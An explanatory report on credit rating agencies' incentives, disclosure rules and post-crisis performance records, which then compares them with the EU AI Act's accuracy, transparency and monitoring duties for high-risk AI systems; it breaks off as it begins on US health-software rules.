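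During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors were suspicious of large issuers' securities, both AAA tranches and lower ones. The suspicion was justified, as the prices of these securities later fell further than those of smaller issuers' securities. Begley and Purnanandam (2016) found another sign that investors did not rely on ratings alone. In mortgage deals with a larger equity tranche (the most junior one), borrowers fell behind on their payments less often than the loans' visible features would predict, and investors paid more for the deals' other securities at any given rating.

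Yields on new mortgage securities helped predict later downgrades and defaults even after accounting for their ratings, particularly in the lower-rated tranches. But AAA tranches made up most of a typical deal, so the most informative yields covered only a small part of the debt.

Other evidence suggests that investors still depended heavily on the agencies. Ammer and Clinton, in *Good News Is No News?*, examined more than 1,300 rating changes on American asset-backed securities. Prices tended to fall when an agency announced a downgrade, and the average effect was stronger than earlier research had found for downgrades of companies and governments. If investors had already worked out the risk themselves, the announcements should have moved prices less.

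This kind of pricing disciplines issuers more than agencies. An investor who doubts a AAA grade can ask for an extra tenth of a percentage point in yield and buy the bond anyway, and the agency still collects its fee. If investors fully discounted inflated grades, issuers would have no reason to seek them, but the discounts that He and colleagues found were evidently too small to remove that incentive. The discounts also don't show that investors had studied the agencies' default records, since knowing which issuers paid the agencies most would have been enough to make them suspicious.

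### When reputation keeps an agency honest

There is also evidence that agencies protect their reputations. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) matched about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with the prices of the borrowers' bonds. If an agency delays a downgrade to please a client, the market has time to notice the trouble first, so the bond's price should fall well before the downgrade. From such price patterns, the paper concluded that concern for reputation influenced the agencies more than the conflict of interest did.

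The result concerns bonds with observable market prices, where delay is easy to detect. Economic models help to explain why the same agencies might behave differently with mortgage securities. The basic calculation is simple. Suppose an agency can earn an extra fee F by inflating a grade. If investors find out, which happens with probability q, it loses future profits worth V. Inflating the grade pays when

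F > q × V

Suppose a rating agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating, but would lose $20 million in future profits if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, few weak bonds default, so the chance of exposure may drop to 3%. The expected loss is then only $600,000, which makes inflating the rating profitable.

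In a 2012 model, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro divided investors into those who take ratings at face value and those who understand the agencies' incentives. Trusting investors will overpay for a security with an inflated grade, so the issuer can pay the agency more for that grade. In the model, ratings are most inflated in booms, when more investors are trusting and agencies run less risk of exposure. Adding a second agency can make matters worse, because issuers can then shop for ratings.

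In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), investors do not know whether a rating agency is committed to honesty or is honest only when that is profitable, and they learn from how its ratings turn out. An opportunistic agency stays honest to protect its reputation if enough of its income comes from simple products, because inflating grades on complex ones would put that income at risk too. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency will inflate at least some of their grades. By 2005, agencies were earning a major share of their income from structured finance, which is complex in this sense.

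Concern for reputation can distort ratings even when nobody is paying for a favourable one. In a model by Mariano (2008), an agency worried about looking wrong may ignore its private information. A monopolist tends to be too harsh, while agencies facing competition may give good ratings to projects they expect to fail.

Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether competition improves ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2009) found that as a third agency grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' corporate ratings rose and became less closely linked to bond yields. But Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, cite research showing that the quality of insurance ratings improved when a newcomer challenged a monopoly. They suggest that the difference may lie in who uses the ratings, or in whether the market starts with one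 agency or two.

### How S&P won back commercial mortgage business

Baghai and Becker studied what a rating agency does after it loses its clients, using a case from commercial mortgage securities, which are built from loans on offices, shops and hotels. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares the hiring of agencies in this market to an auction in which each agency bids by stating what a security needs to earn a AAA grade.

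In December 2010, S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income could cover its loan payments. It used the new method to rate "fusion" deals, which mix large and small loans, but its reports to investors still showed figures from the old method. Investors began asking questions in July 2011. S&P then withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close, which halted the sale for weeks. For more than a year afterwards, no issuer hired S&P to rate a fusion deal.

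S&P published new criteria in September 2012, which some investors considered lenient, and JP Morgan hired the agency within weeks. Baghai and Becker compared S&P's grades with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches in 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014. Before July 2011, S&P's grades matched the other two agencies' on every tranche. Afterwards they were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, or more than a fifth of a notch excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA.

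S&P was generous mainly to large deals and to issuers with a large market share. Its ratings of other commercial mortgage securities, where it had not lost business, did not change relative to its competitors' ratings. S&P regained only part of the share of fusion deals it had lost.

A fifth of a notch is a small change, and Baghai and Becker could not prove that it won the business back, since S&P may also have cut its fees. They also could not check whether S&P was too generous or Moody's and Fitch too strict, because none of the deals issued after July 2011 had defaulted by the time of their study. But the timing and the favoured clients fit an attempt to regain market share through higher ratings. The SEC later brought fraud charges over S&P's conduct. S&P settled them for about $58 million, and the SEC barred it from rating fusion deals for a year from January 2015.

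This episode is a problem for the theory behind disclosure. Clients did punish an agency by leaving, but they left over a ruined sale rather than a high default rate, and the agency apparently responded by making its ratings more attractive to issuers. Losing business makes an agency more accurate only if the lost clients want accuracy.

### The weakest link

Disclosure was least effective at getting customers to switch agencies. Large institutions could obtain the record and compare agencies, but the issuer chose the agency, and it usually wanted a high rating from one that investors and regulators would accept. Even after the mortgage crisis, Moody's, S&P and Fitch controlled 97% of the regulated US rating industry through 2013 (deHaan, 2016, *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*).

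We can be fairly confident that market share did not follow published performance in corporate ratings between 2000 and 2009, because the pattern is strong and Bai found it in several tests. The reasons are much less certain. Legal privileges, brand loyalty, hard-to-use data and issuers' preference for high grades would all produce this pattern, and so might a lack of real differences between the agencies. These explanations imply different remedies. A common reporting format would help if hard-to-use data were the main obstacle, but it would do little to deter an issuer that already knew which agency was the most lenient and wanted to hire it.

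## What standardised disclosure changed after the crisis

In 2007 each agency calculated its default rates in its own way, and US regulators took seven years to change that. The SEC first made agencies release raw data so that outsiders could calculate the rates themselves, and when that failed, it prescribed a single method.

### The rating histories of 2009

The SEC adopted two rules on rating histories in 2009. The February rule required an agency to publish the histories of a random 10% of its issuer-paid ratings in every class where it had at least 500 such ratings. The November rule covered every rating first issued since 26 June 2007, whoever had paid for it. Agencies could delay publishing rating changes by one year for issuer-paid ratings and two years for all others, which protected their sales of current data.

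GAO examined the files of the seven issuer-pays agencies in 2010 and found it could not produce comparable statistics from them. The files did not reliably show which borrowers had defaulted, because the SEC had asked for rating changes but not defaults. They had no codebook explaining the fields, so an outsider could not be sure that two agencies meant the same thing by the same entry. They also left out ratings the agencies had already withdrawn.

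Leaving out companies that no longer had ratings could make a bad record look perfect. Suppose an agency rated 1,000 companies B in 2000. By 2009, 300 had defaulted and lost their ratings, 400 had repaid their debts and 300 still had ratings. A random 10% sample of the remaining ratings would contain 30 histories and no defaults, even though 30% of the original companies had defaulted.

Even a sample that included withdrawn ratings would have contained few defaults in the safer grades. At S&P's average default rate for BBB companies, a 10% sample of 1,000 such companies would include about one default every three or four years.

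The November rule avoided sampling, but its starting date excluded companies that an agency had first rated in earlier decades, along with most of the mortgage securities that failed in the crisis. The file also could not be used to calculate a ten-year default rate until 2017.

### One method and one table

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, in July 2010. The Act required the SEC to make rating agencies publish performance figures that investors could compare, that people with different levels of expertise could understand, and that included withdrawn ratings. The SEC proposed rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014. According to the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), the new version of Form NRSRO took effect on 1 January 2015, almost four and a half years after the Act.

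Every agency now follows the same steps for Exhibit 1. It takes all the borrowers or securities in a class that had a rating on a date one, three or ten years before the end of the latest calendar year. It tracks this single cohort to the end of the period and gives each member one outcome: a grade, default, paid off, or withdrawn for another reason. Each row of the table starts with the number of ratings in the cohort, and its percentages add up to 100. Structured finance has separate tables for products such as home mortgage securities, commercial mortgage securities and CDOs.

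This is a hypothetical row from a ten-year table, with some of the grades combined to save space.

| Grade at start | Number | A or higher | BBB | BB or lower | Default | Paid off | Withdrawn (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 1,000 | 9% | 24% | 7% | 3% | 42% | 15% |

The published default rate is 3%, but a reader can now calculate alternatives. Excluding every borrower whose rating ended early without a default gives 3/43, or 7%. An investor may prefer to keep the borrowers who repaid, since bondholders lost nothing on those debts, and exclude only the 15% whose ratings were withdrawn for reasons other than default or repayment. That gives 3/85, or 3.5%. A reader can also estimate the rate with defaults among that 15% included. If they defaulted at twice the rate of the other 85%, the true rate for the cohort was about 4%. If all of them defaulted, it was 18%. None of these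 calculations was possible with the 2009 filings that gave only a percentage.

The rule still lets each agency choose its grades, what they mean, and when it treats a borrower as being in default. The agency explains its definition of default in its filing, and a distressed exchange counts only if that definition covers it. The table does not show what happened to borrowers after their ratings were withdrawn. It also does not show when in the period ratings ended, so readers cannot reproduce the year-by-year adjustment that Moody's uses.

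The SEC's choice of a single cohort stops agencies from picking a flattering average, but it also excludes earlier defaults. The ten-year tables published in 2026 begin at the end of 2015, so they contain no defaults from 2008 or 2009. An investor who wants to know how a grade performs in a severe recession has to use the older filings or the agencies' voluntary studies.

The 2014 rule also replaced the two sets of rating histories with one. Since June 2015 agencies have had to publish the history of every rating outstanding on or after 15 June 2012, so this record also starts after the crisis. Standard fields identify the borrower and give the date and reason for each change, including default and withdrawal. A history stays in the file for at least 15 years after the agency withdraws the rating, so failed borrowers no longer disappear from it.

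### Why the SEC did not fix what a grade means

A common table makes default rates easier to compare but does not show what the rates should have been. Congress had asked the SEC to study a more ambitious reform, in which every agency would use the same letter ratings, assess borrowers under the same economic stress, and tie each rating to a range of default probabilities and losses under that stress. Outsiders could then have tested the agencies' calibration directly.

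SEC staff advised against a uniform rating scale in September 2012. They thought it might not be feasible because the agencies' scales and methods differed so much, and they preferred to make methods and results more transparent. Critics also feared that a uniform scale would discourage agencies from thinking independently or improving their models.

A grade that promises a default rate under a specified stress is hard to check, because that stress rarely occurs. Suppose an A grade meant that no more than 0.5% of borrowers would default in a year when output fell by 4%. If output fell by 2% and 0.4% defaulted, checking the grade would require a model, and the agencies would disagree about the model. Still, a fixed range would have exposed gross errors, although only after the defaults. With such a range in place, agencies could not have responded to the 29% default rate on A-grade subprime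 bonds by saying that their letters were only rankings.

In June 2008 the SEC also proposed that agencies either publish a report with each structured finance rating or use different symbols for these products, so that investors would not confuse an AAA tranche with an AAA company. It deferred the proposal in November 2009, effectively dropping it. The EU did require a distinguishing mark, and agencies add "sf" to the letter rating. Dodd-Frank requires an agency to use each symbol consistently across all the types of debt it rates with that symbol. The SEC enforces this through the agency's written procedures but does not check whether default rates match.

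### Europe's central repository

In the EU, the agencies' supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), calculates the statistics. Agencies send it their rating data in a standard form, and its central repository, CEREP, produces default rates and transition matrices. Users can choose the period and the type of debt, and every agency's figures are calculated the same way. In the United States, each agency fills in its own table, and readers have to collect the filings one by one.

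ESMA added a second public database, the European Rating Platform, in December 2016. It shows individual ratings, whereas CEREP shows aggregate statistics. Neither database covers the whole market, because the EU's rating law exempts private ratings that are commissioned by one client and not distributed.

### The liability that agencies declined

Dodd-Frank was also meant to make agencies answer for their ratings in court. A company selling securities to the American public must give investors a prospectus. If the prospectus quotes an expert, such as an accountant, and the expert's part is misleading, buyers can sue the expert, who must then prove that they investigated properly. An SEC rule had exempted NRSROs from this liability since the early 1980s, but Dodd-Frank ended the exemption on 22 July 2010.

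An issuer now needed a rating agency's written consent to include its rating in a prospectus, and the large agencies refused to give it. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out, but SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose in the prospectus any rating on which the sale depended, so public sales of these securities were about to stop.

Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help, and on the day the exemption ended, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against issuers that omitted the ratings. The relief was to last six months, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. Agencies kept selling ratings, investors kept using them, and the prospectuses contained less information than before. The liability failed because an agency could avoid it by withholding a signature, without losing business.

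### Did the ratings get better?

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010. The study did not find that ratings became more accurate or that downgrades became more informative to investors, as would be expected if the Act had made the agencies more careful. After allowing for differences between companies, the odds that a bond had a junk grade were 1.19 times what they had been before. If 30% of similar bonds had been junk before the Act, about 34% would have been afterwards.

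The agencies also gave more false warnings (junk grades for bonds that did not default within a year), and their downgrades moved market prices less. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a smaller market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies had lowered grades to protect themselves, without learning more about the borrowers.

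Comparing two periods cannot fully separate the effects of the law from those of the economy. Few companies default in a recovery, so more junk grades turn out to be false warnings even if the agencies have not changed how they rate. The study also ended before the standard tables began in 2015, so it provides evidence about the effects of the threat of lawsuits and penalties and of the damage the crisis did to the agencies' reputations, but not about the effect of comparable statistics.

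Congress had also hoped that competition from newer agencies would improve the market, and in some products they have become serious rivals to the old ones. The table uses SEC staff figures for the first half of 2024. Its columns add up to more than 100% because most deals have ratings from several agencies.

| Agency | Asset-backed securities | Mortgage securities, excluding commercial | Pools of company loans |
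|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 54.5% | 14.8% | 54.4% |
| Moody's | 52.4% | 12.9% | 47.5% |
| Fitch | 49.1% | 62.6% | 41.0% |
| KBRA | 20.1% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| DBRS | 12.9% | 46.0% | 0% |

S&P and Moody's have lost most of the market in which their ratings failed worst, perhaps because new competitors gave higher grades rather than because of their own bad record. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied the agencies that entered structured finance after the crisis, when the established agencies' reputations were poor and an honest newcomer should have had its best chance. The entrants gave higher grades than the established agencies, especially on tranches that receive only interest payments. As the entrants gained market share, the established agencies' grades became more generous too.

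Few of the securities had defaulted by then, and the higher grades could be correct if the established agencies had become too strict after the crisis. But the pattern resembles what Baghai and Becker found when S&P was trying to win back commercial mortgage business. It suggests that issuers still preferred generous agencies after the law made comparable data a goal.

### Examination reports without names

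Dodd-Frank requires SEC staff to examine every NRSRO each year and publish a summary of what they find. These reports could have helped customers choose between agencies, because they cover conduct that default rates do not reveal. The first came out in September 2011 and the latest in April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*.

The early reports did not name the agencies at fault, so readers could learn that the problems were common but not which agencies to avoid. According to Carrier Management (2013), the third report found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods when deciding ratings. Four of the smaller agencies had also failed to keep their analysts separate from their sales staff.

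The staff report of January 2025 again withheld the agencies' names. It described problems at eight of the ten agencies under labels such as "Large NRSRO #2", in random order. Large NRSRO #2 had published incomplete rating histories for several years, leaving out a significant number of ratings in one category. The only large agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so anyone who had used the histories to compare all three would know that one agency's were incomplete, but not which results to discard.

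Two other agencies had not recorded why their grade for an asset-backed security differed materially from their model's result. Griffin and Tang had found the same kind of gap between grade and model in CDO ratings before the crisis. One of the two agencies argued that its model was not a substantial part of the rating process, but the staff disagreed after reading the files and interviewing the analysts. At a small agency, a senior employee who helped sell ratings told an analyst that many ratings needed to change, and the agency then hurriedly called a committee meeting to change them.

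The law lets the SEC decide how much to publish, and by withholding the agencies' names it gives up the market pressure that disclosure was supposed to create. There are reasons for anonymity. The findings are staff conclusions that no court or hearing has tested, and agencies may report their own mistakes more readily if customers will not hear about them. One large agency, for example, reported that an analyst had voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned.

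### Private ratings and the insurers that need them

The SEC has removed ratings from most of its own rules. By 2010 it had taken them out of six rules and two forms. Dodd-Frank required it to remove the rest. At the end of 2013 it took them out of the brokers' capital rule, for which it had invented the NRSRO title, and in 2015 it took them out of the rules for money market funds. State insurance regulators still rely on ratings, which has helped to create a large market for ratings that the public never sees.

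An agency gives a private rating only to the borrower or selected investors. These ratings are common in private credit, where funds or insurers lend directly to companies. The agency must still disclose its method, the quality of its data and how sensitive the rating is to its assumptions, but only to those who receive the rating.

Insurers need the ratings because of rules set by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators. The NAIC converts a rating into one of six categories that determine how much capital an insurer must hold. Categories 1 and 2 are investment grade, and an unrated loan goes into category 6, which requires the most capital. An insurer can ask the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office to assess the loan or use a rating from an agency.

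A bond buyer normally wants an accurate grade, even if the issuer wants a high one. But an insurer that makes a private loan also gains from a high grade, because it can hold less capital. Nobody in the transaction has a strong reason to complain about a generous rating, so the regulator most needs to see the rating agency's track record.

Private ratings made up 25% of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 and 42% (8,229 filings) in 2024, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) by SFA, a structured finance trade body. Small and medium-sized agencies, led by Egan-Jones and KBRA, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. Egan-Jones issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or about 180 per analyst, according to a Financial Times article that Scope Ratings (2026), a German agency, sent to ESMA in response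 to a call for evidence.

The best-known evidence that these grades are too high comes from a study that the NAIC later withdrew. It compared private ratings in 2023 with the Securities Valuation Office's assessments and found that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. The gap was 3 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Of 109 securities that moved from an assessment by the office to a private rating, about 80% received a higher grade and 4% a lower one.

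Fitch cited the study in May 2025 in a report criticising KBRA and other agencies. KBRA called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of using it to win market share. The NAIC had already taken the study off its website that month for "further editorial work". Fitch stood by its report, saying earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions.

The figures are weaker evidence of inflation than they appear. An insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating that it expects to be lower than the grade it already has, so most of the 109 securities would have moved up even if every agency were honest. The Securities Valuation Office might also grade too strictly. Default rates could help settle whether the private ratings are inflated, but most of these ratings are recent and outsiders cannot track them individually. Insurers' selective use of private ratings does not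 easily explain why the gap was wider at small agencies, although those agencies may have rated different kinds of loan.

Later evidence has not ended the dispute. In June, the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported on new research concluding that ratings systematically understate the risk of private-credit investments. The same month, KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) put the stability of its private ratings at 96.1%, compared with 96% for its public ones. KBRA's *Unpublished Ratings Same Standards Different Distribution* says the agency's annual performance study covers both kinds.

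However, the stability of ratings is a poor answer to the charge that they are inflated, because a grade that starts three notches too high and never changes is still stable. It would be more useful to publish separate default rates for private ratings, with the size of each cohort and the reasons for withdrawals, as the 2014 table does for each class of debt.

US regulators have started to examine the ratings themselves. The SEC cannot judge their quality, and until recently the NAIC accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC. The NAIC acknowledged in a November 2024 request for proposals that this could amount to "blind reliance". That August, it had voted to let the Securities Valuation Office challenge a rating that did not reasonably reflect an investment's risk. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but the NAIC has delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private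 Credit*. Rodriguez (2026) reported in September, in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, that the NAIC was planning new checks on ratings, on how insurers value their loans and on offshore reinsurance.

The SEC does control registration. Egan-Jones lost its registration to rate government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago, and later applied to regain it. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026), the SEC questioned whether the company had the money and managers "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". After the SEC's decision, Egan-Jones issued a statement outlining "its path to registration", which suggests the application had not succeeded. The company remains an NRSRO for other types of debt, and insurers can still use its private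 ratings of company loans.

The published record is staying much the same. In June 2026 the SEC asked for comments on extending its authority to collect Form NRSRO, which 11 agencies now have to file, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*. The NAIC's planned power to challenge a rating differs from these filings because the Securities Valuation Office can compare a grade with its own analysis of the loan without waiting for the borrower to default.

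## What the rules require AI providers to report

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must state what accuracy a customer can expect. The provider must then monitor how the system performs, but unlike rating agencies, which must publish how their past grades turned out, it doesn't have to publish the results.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control. The list also covers scoring people's creditworthiness, but not rating companies. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices and lifts. The X-ray system described earlier would normally fall under Annex I because it is a medical device.

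### What the instructions must tell a deployer

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The provider of the X-ray system would have to declare the system's 90% accuracy, explain what the figure measures, and warn hospitals if it knew that accuracy fell on images from older scanners.

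The provider must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". Suppose 750 of the 1,000 test X-rays came from men and 250 from women, and the system got 92% of the men's right and 84% of the women's. Its overall accuracy would still be 90%. A hospital that treats mostly women would need the separate figures, but the provider first decides whether reporting them is appropriate. Information about the test data is also required only "when appropriate".

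The Act never defines accuracy. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, written for the think tank CERRE, points out that the Commission uses the word broadly. In statistics, accuracy means closeness to the true value, but in its request to the standards bodies, the Commission used it for a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". On that reading, speed or completeness could count too, so a declared accuracy of 90% might not mean that 90% of the answers were right. *Recital 74*, in the Act's preamble, urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty of its own.

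### Who sees each item

The provider must also write technical documentation, which is much more detailed than the instructions. Under *Annex IV*, it includes test logs, signed test reports, accuracy for specific groups and the reasons the chosen metrics suit the system. This file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check some systems before sale. Deployers have no general right to see it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

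The public can see some of the information in an EU database of Annex III systems. *Annex VIII* requires providers to upload their instructions for use, and *Article 71* makes most of the database public, so anyone should be able to look up the declared accuracy of a hiring tool. But providers don't upload instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, and the database doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because of Annex I, such as the X-ray reader.

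| Information | Deployer | Authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy, metrics and known limits | Yes | Yes | For most Annex III systems |
| Accuracy for specific groups | When appropriate | Yes | If the public instructions include it |
| Test reports and reasons for choosing the metrics | No duty to share | Yes | No |
| Plan for monitoring after sale | No duty to share | Yes | No |
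| Results of that monitoring | No duty to share | On request | No |

Article 72, in the last row, is the closest equivalent to a default record. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, partly from deployers, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Since Article 15 requires consistent accuracy over the whole life of a system, a provider should notice if the accuracy of its X-ray reader has fallen from 90% to 80%. But Article 72 does not require the provider to tell other hospitals or the public. Schnurr recommends that providers add what they learn to the instructions and make the new version available to every deployer.

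The monitoring duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement agencies, whose use of AI is least visible to the public. A provider may therefore never learn how well its system works in some of the cases where an error could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended version requires only guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have little official help in deciding which outcomes to track or for how long. Rating agencies had similar freedom under the SEC's first form, which did not define its short, medium and long periods.

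### Does the Act require calibrated confidence?

None of these provisions expressly requires a system to give a confidence score with each output, or requires any scores it does give to be calibrated. For example, a provider can declare 90% accuracy and sell an X-ray system that gives only a result for each image, with no confidence score.

Article 13 may imply part of such a duty, because it requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The earlier X-ray system shows 99% beside every verdict but is right only 90% of the time. A doctor who believes the number will skip second readings that she should order. She can hardly interpret the output properly unless the provider tells her how often verdicts marked 99% are correct. Article 15 supports the same conclusion, because it requires providers to declare the "relevant" metrics,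 and calibration is relevant when the output is a probability.

This argument covers only systems that display a score. The provider could also get around it easily by stating in the instructions that the score ranks cases and should not be read as a probability. S&P has long said much the same about its grades. With that instruction, the doctor would know not to trust the 99%, but she still wouldn't know which verdicts to doubt.

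Schnurr interprets Article 13 less strictly. He thinks general information about a system's capabilities, limits and risks will usually be enough for deployers to interpret its outputs. Some risky uses may justify more, such as a model simple enough for a person to follow or a separate explanation of each result. But an explanation is not a confidence score. It might show that a shadow on the left lung led to a diagnosis, but not how often such diagnoses are right.

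The guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), is not legally binding, but it comes closer to recommending confidence scores. It says a system's output should "ideally" come with a measure of uncertainty, and that providers should document how confident a model is in its results. In one example, a system for choosing which employees to promote combines several models and derives a confidence value from their responses. That value can mislead if the models share a flaw, as S&P's and Moody's models of mortgage securities did.

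Another of AESIA's examples shows how a provider could follow the guide and still reveal nothing about calibration. A system estimates the probability that a complaint is false, and its provider chooses to measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen false complaint a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. It is the rating agencies' Gini ratio on a different scale:

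Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

S&P Global's Gini ratio of 89.4% for companies corresponds to an AUC of 0.947. Neither metric measures calibration, so the AUC would stay the same if the system halved every probability it reported. AESIA's imaginary provider also reports a table of right and wrong classifications, but the table doesn't test the probabilities either.

The Act does not require providers to produce a confidence score. Its most defensible reading is that they must explain any score they choose to display. Whether they must also calibrate the score is open to argument, and courts cannot settle the question until Articles 13 and 15 apply.

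### When the duties begin

Articles 13 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The EU set these dates in an amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start.

Older systems may never have to comply. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the Act will not require the provider to declare the tool's accuracy. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The SEC's November 2009 rule on rating histories also left out older ratings.

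The amendment also narrowed the duties for products. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly. For the remaining products, the Commission can limit many of the Act's requirements, including these two articles, where other EU laws already protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements to limit, so the provider of a medical system can't yet know exactly what it will have to declare under the Act.

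The starting date for monitoring is less clear. The EU postponed the articles that classify systems as high-risk and set the accuracy requirements, but it did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for systems in some Annex I products. The duty probably has little effect so far, because the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor do not apply yet.

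### The missing accuracy standard

The Act leaves the details to technical standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its system complies with the corresponding part of the law, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including accuracy.

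One draft standard, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness, which is a system's ability to cope with errors and unexpected conditions. DIN, Germany's standards body, gives 15 May 2025 as the project's start date in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Serbia's standards body, ISS, closed its comment period on the draft on 6 January 2026. Accuracy then became a separate project, prEN 18229-4, which DIN says began on 4 August 2026.

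In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to finish the main AI standards by the end of 2026, including a small group to complete the six most delayed drafts. A project that started in August was bound to have difficulty meeting that deadline, even if the drafters could reuse earlier work. Other standards have moved faster. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the bodies adopted a standard on providers' quality management on 12 July. The Commission must still review each standard after publication before the standard can give providers the presumption of compliance.

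The new standard may also leave open the most important choice, which is what metric to use. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's contents as terms, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. It will be difficult to specify one metric for either X-ray readers or hiring tools in a standard that covers both.

### What a provider can choose in the meantime

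AESIA tells providers to select their own metrics, taking account of the system's purpose and the risks it creates. The choice can change the declared figure a great deal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test X-rays show cancer. A system flags 40 of those 50, and also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients by mistake. Its provider could truthfully declare any of these figures:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
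|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are right | (40 + 855)/1,000 | 89.5% |
| Share of cancers found | 40/50 | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients cleared | 855/950 | 90% |
| Share of flagged patients who have cancer | 40/135 | 29.6% |

A system that never flagged anyone would find no cancers, but it would be right 95% of the time because 950 of the 1,000 patients are healthy. It would score higher on accuracy, the most familiar metric, than the system that finds four cancers in five. AESIA suggests comparing a system with a trivial one like this to put its score in context, but providers don't have to publish the comparison.

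A provider must justify its metrics in the technical documentation, so it can't pick the most flattering number without giving a reason. But customers do not see the justification. They may also be unable to compare two competing systems if one provider declares the share of cancers found and the other overall accuracy. GAO found the same problem in the rating agencies' 2009 filings.

Schnurr proposes agreeing on metrics, test procedures and test data separately for each area of use. Providers could report the results on model cards, short documents that many developers already publish to describe a model's purpose, training and test results. He would add a description of the whole system, since a hospital, for example, buys the surrounding software as well as the model. He also wants standard test sets to change over time so providers can't tune their systems to known questions.

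Schnurr suggests that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a conventional technical system if one is in common use and is more accurate. If radiologists correctly classify 92% of a set of X-rays, a system that scores 90% would normally fail. Other AI systems could raise this minimum, but only once their accuracy had been established for a reasonable time and was not exceptional. A provider could still sell a system below the minimum by proving that its benefits to society outweighed its risks.

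This gives "appropriate" a testable meaning, although an average can hide a worse mix of errors. A system that is as accurate as radiologists overall might miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The proposal also works badly where nobody knows the right answer. Schnurr gives the example of hiring, where people disagree about what makes a good choice. For such systems, he instead asks case by case whether accuracy is high enough to avoid creating risks for users.

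He wrote his paper independently, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in flexible rules, were among the organisations that supported or advised the project behind it. Still, the common metrics he calls for would reduce providers' freedom, and they go further than the SEC was willing to in 2007.

### US rules on health software and medical devices

The United States has no general equivalent of Articles 13 and 15. Its closest federal rules concern health care. The health department certifies electronic patient-record software. In January 2024 it published a rule, HTI-1, on the predictive tools that come with that software, such as one that estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

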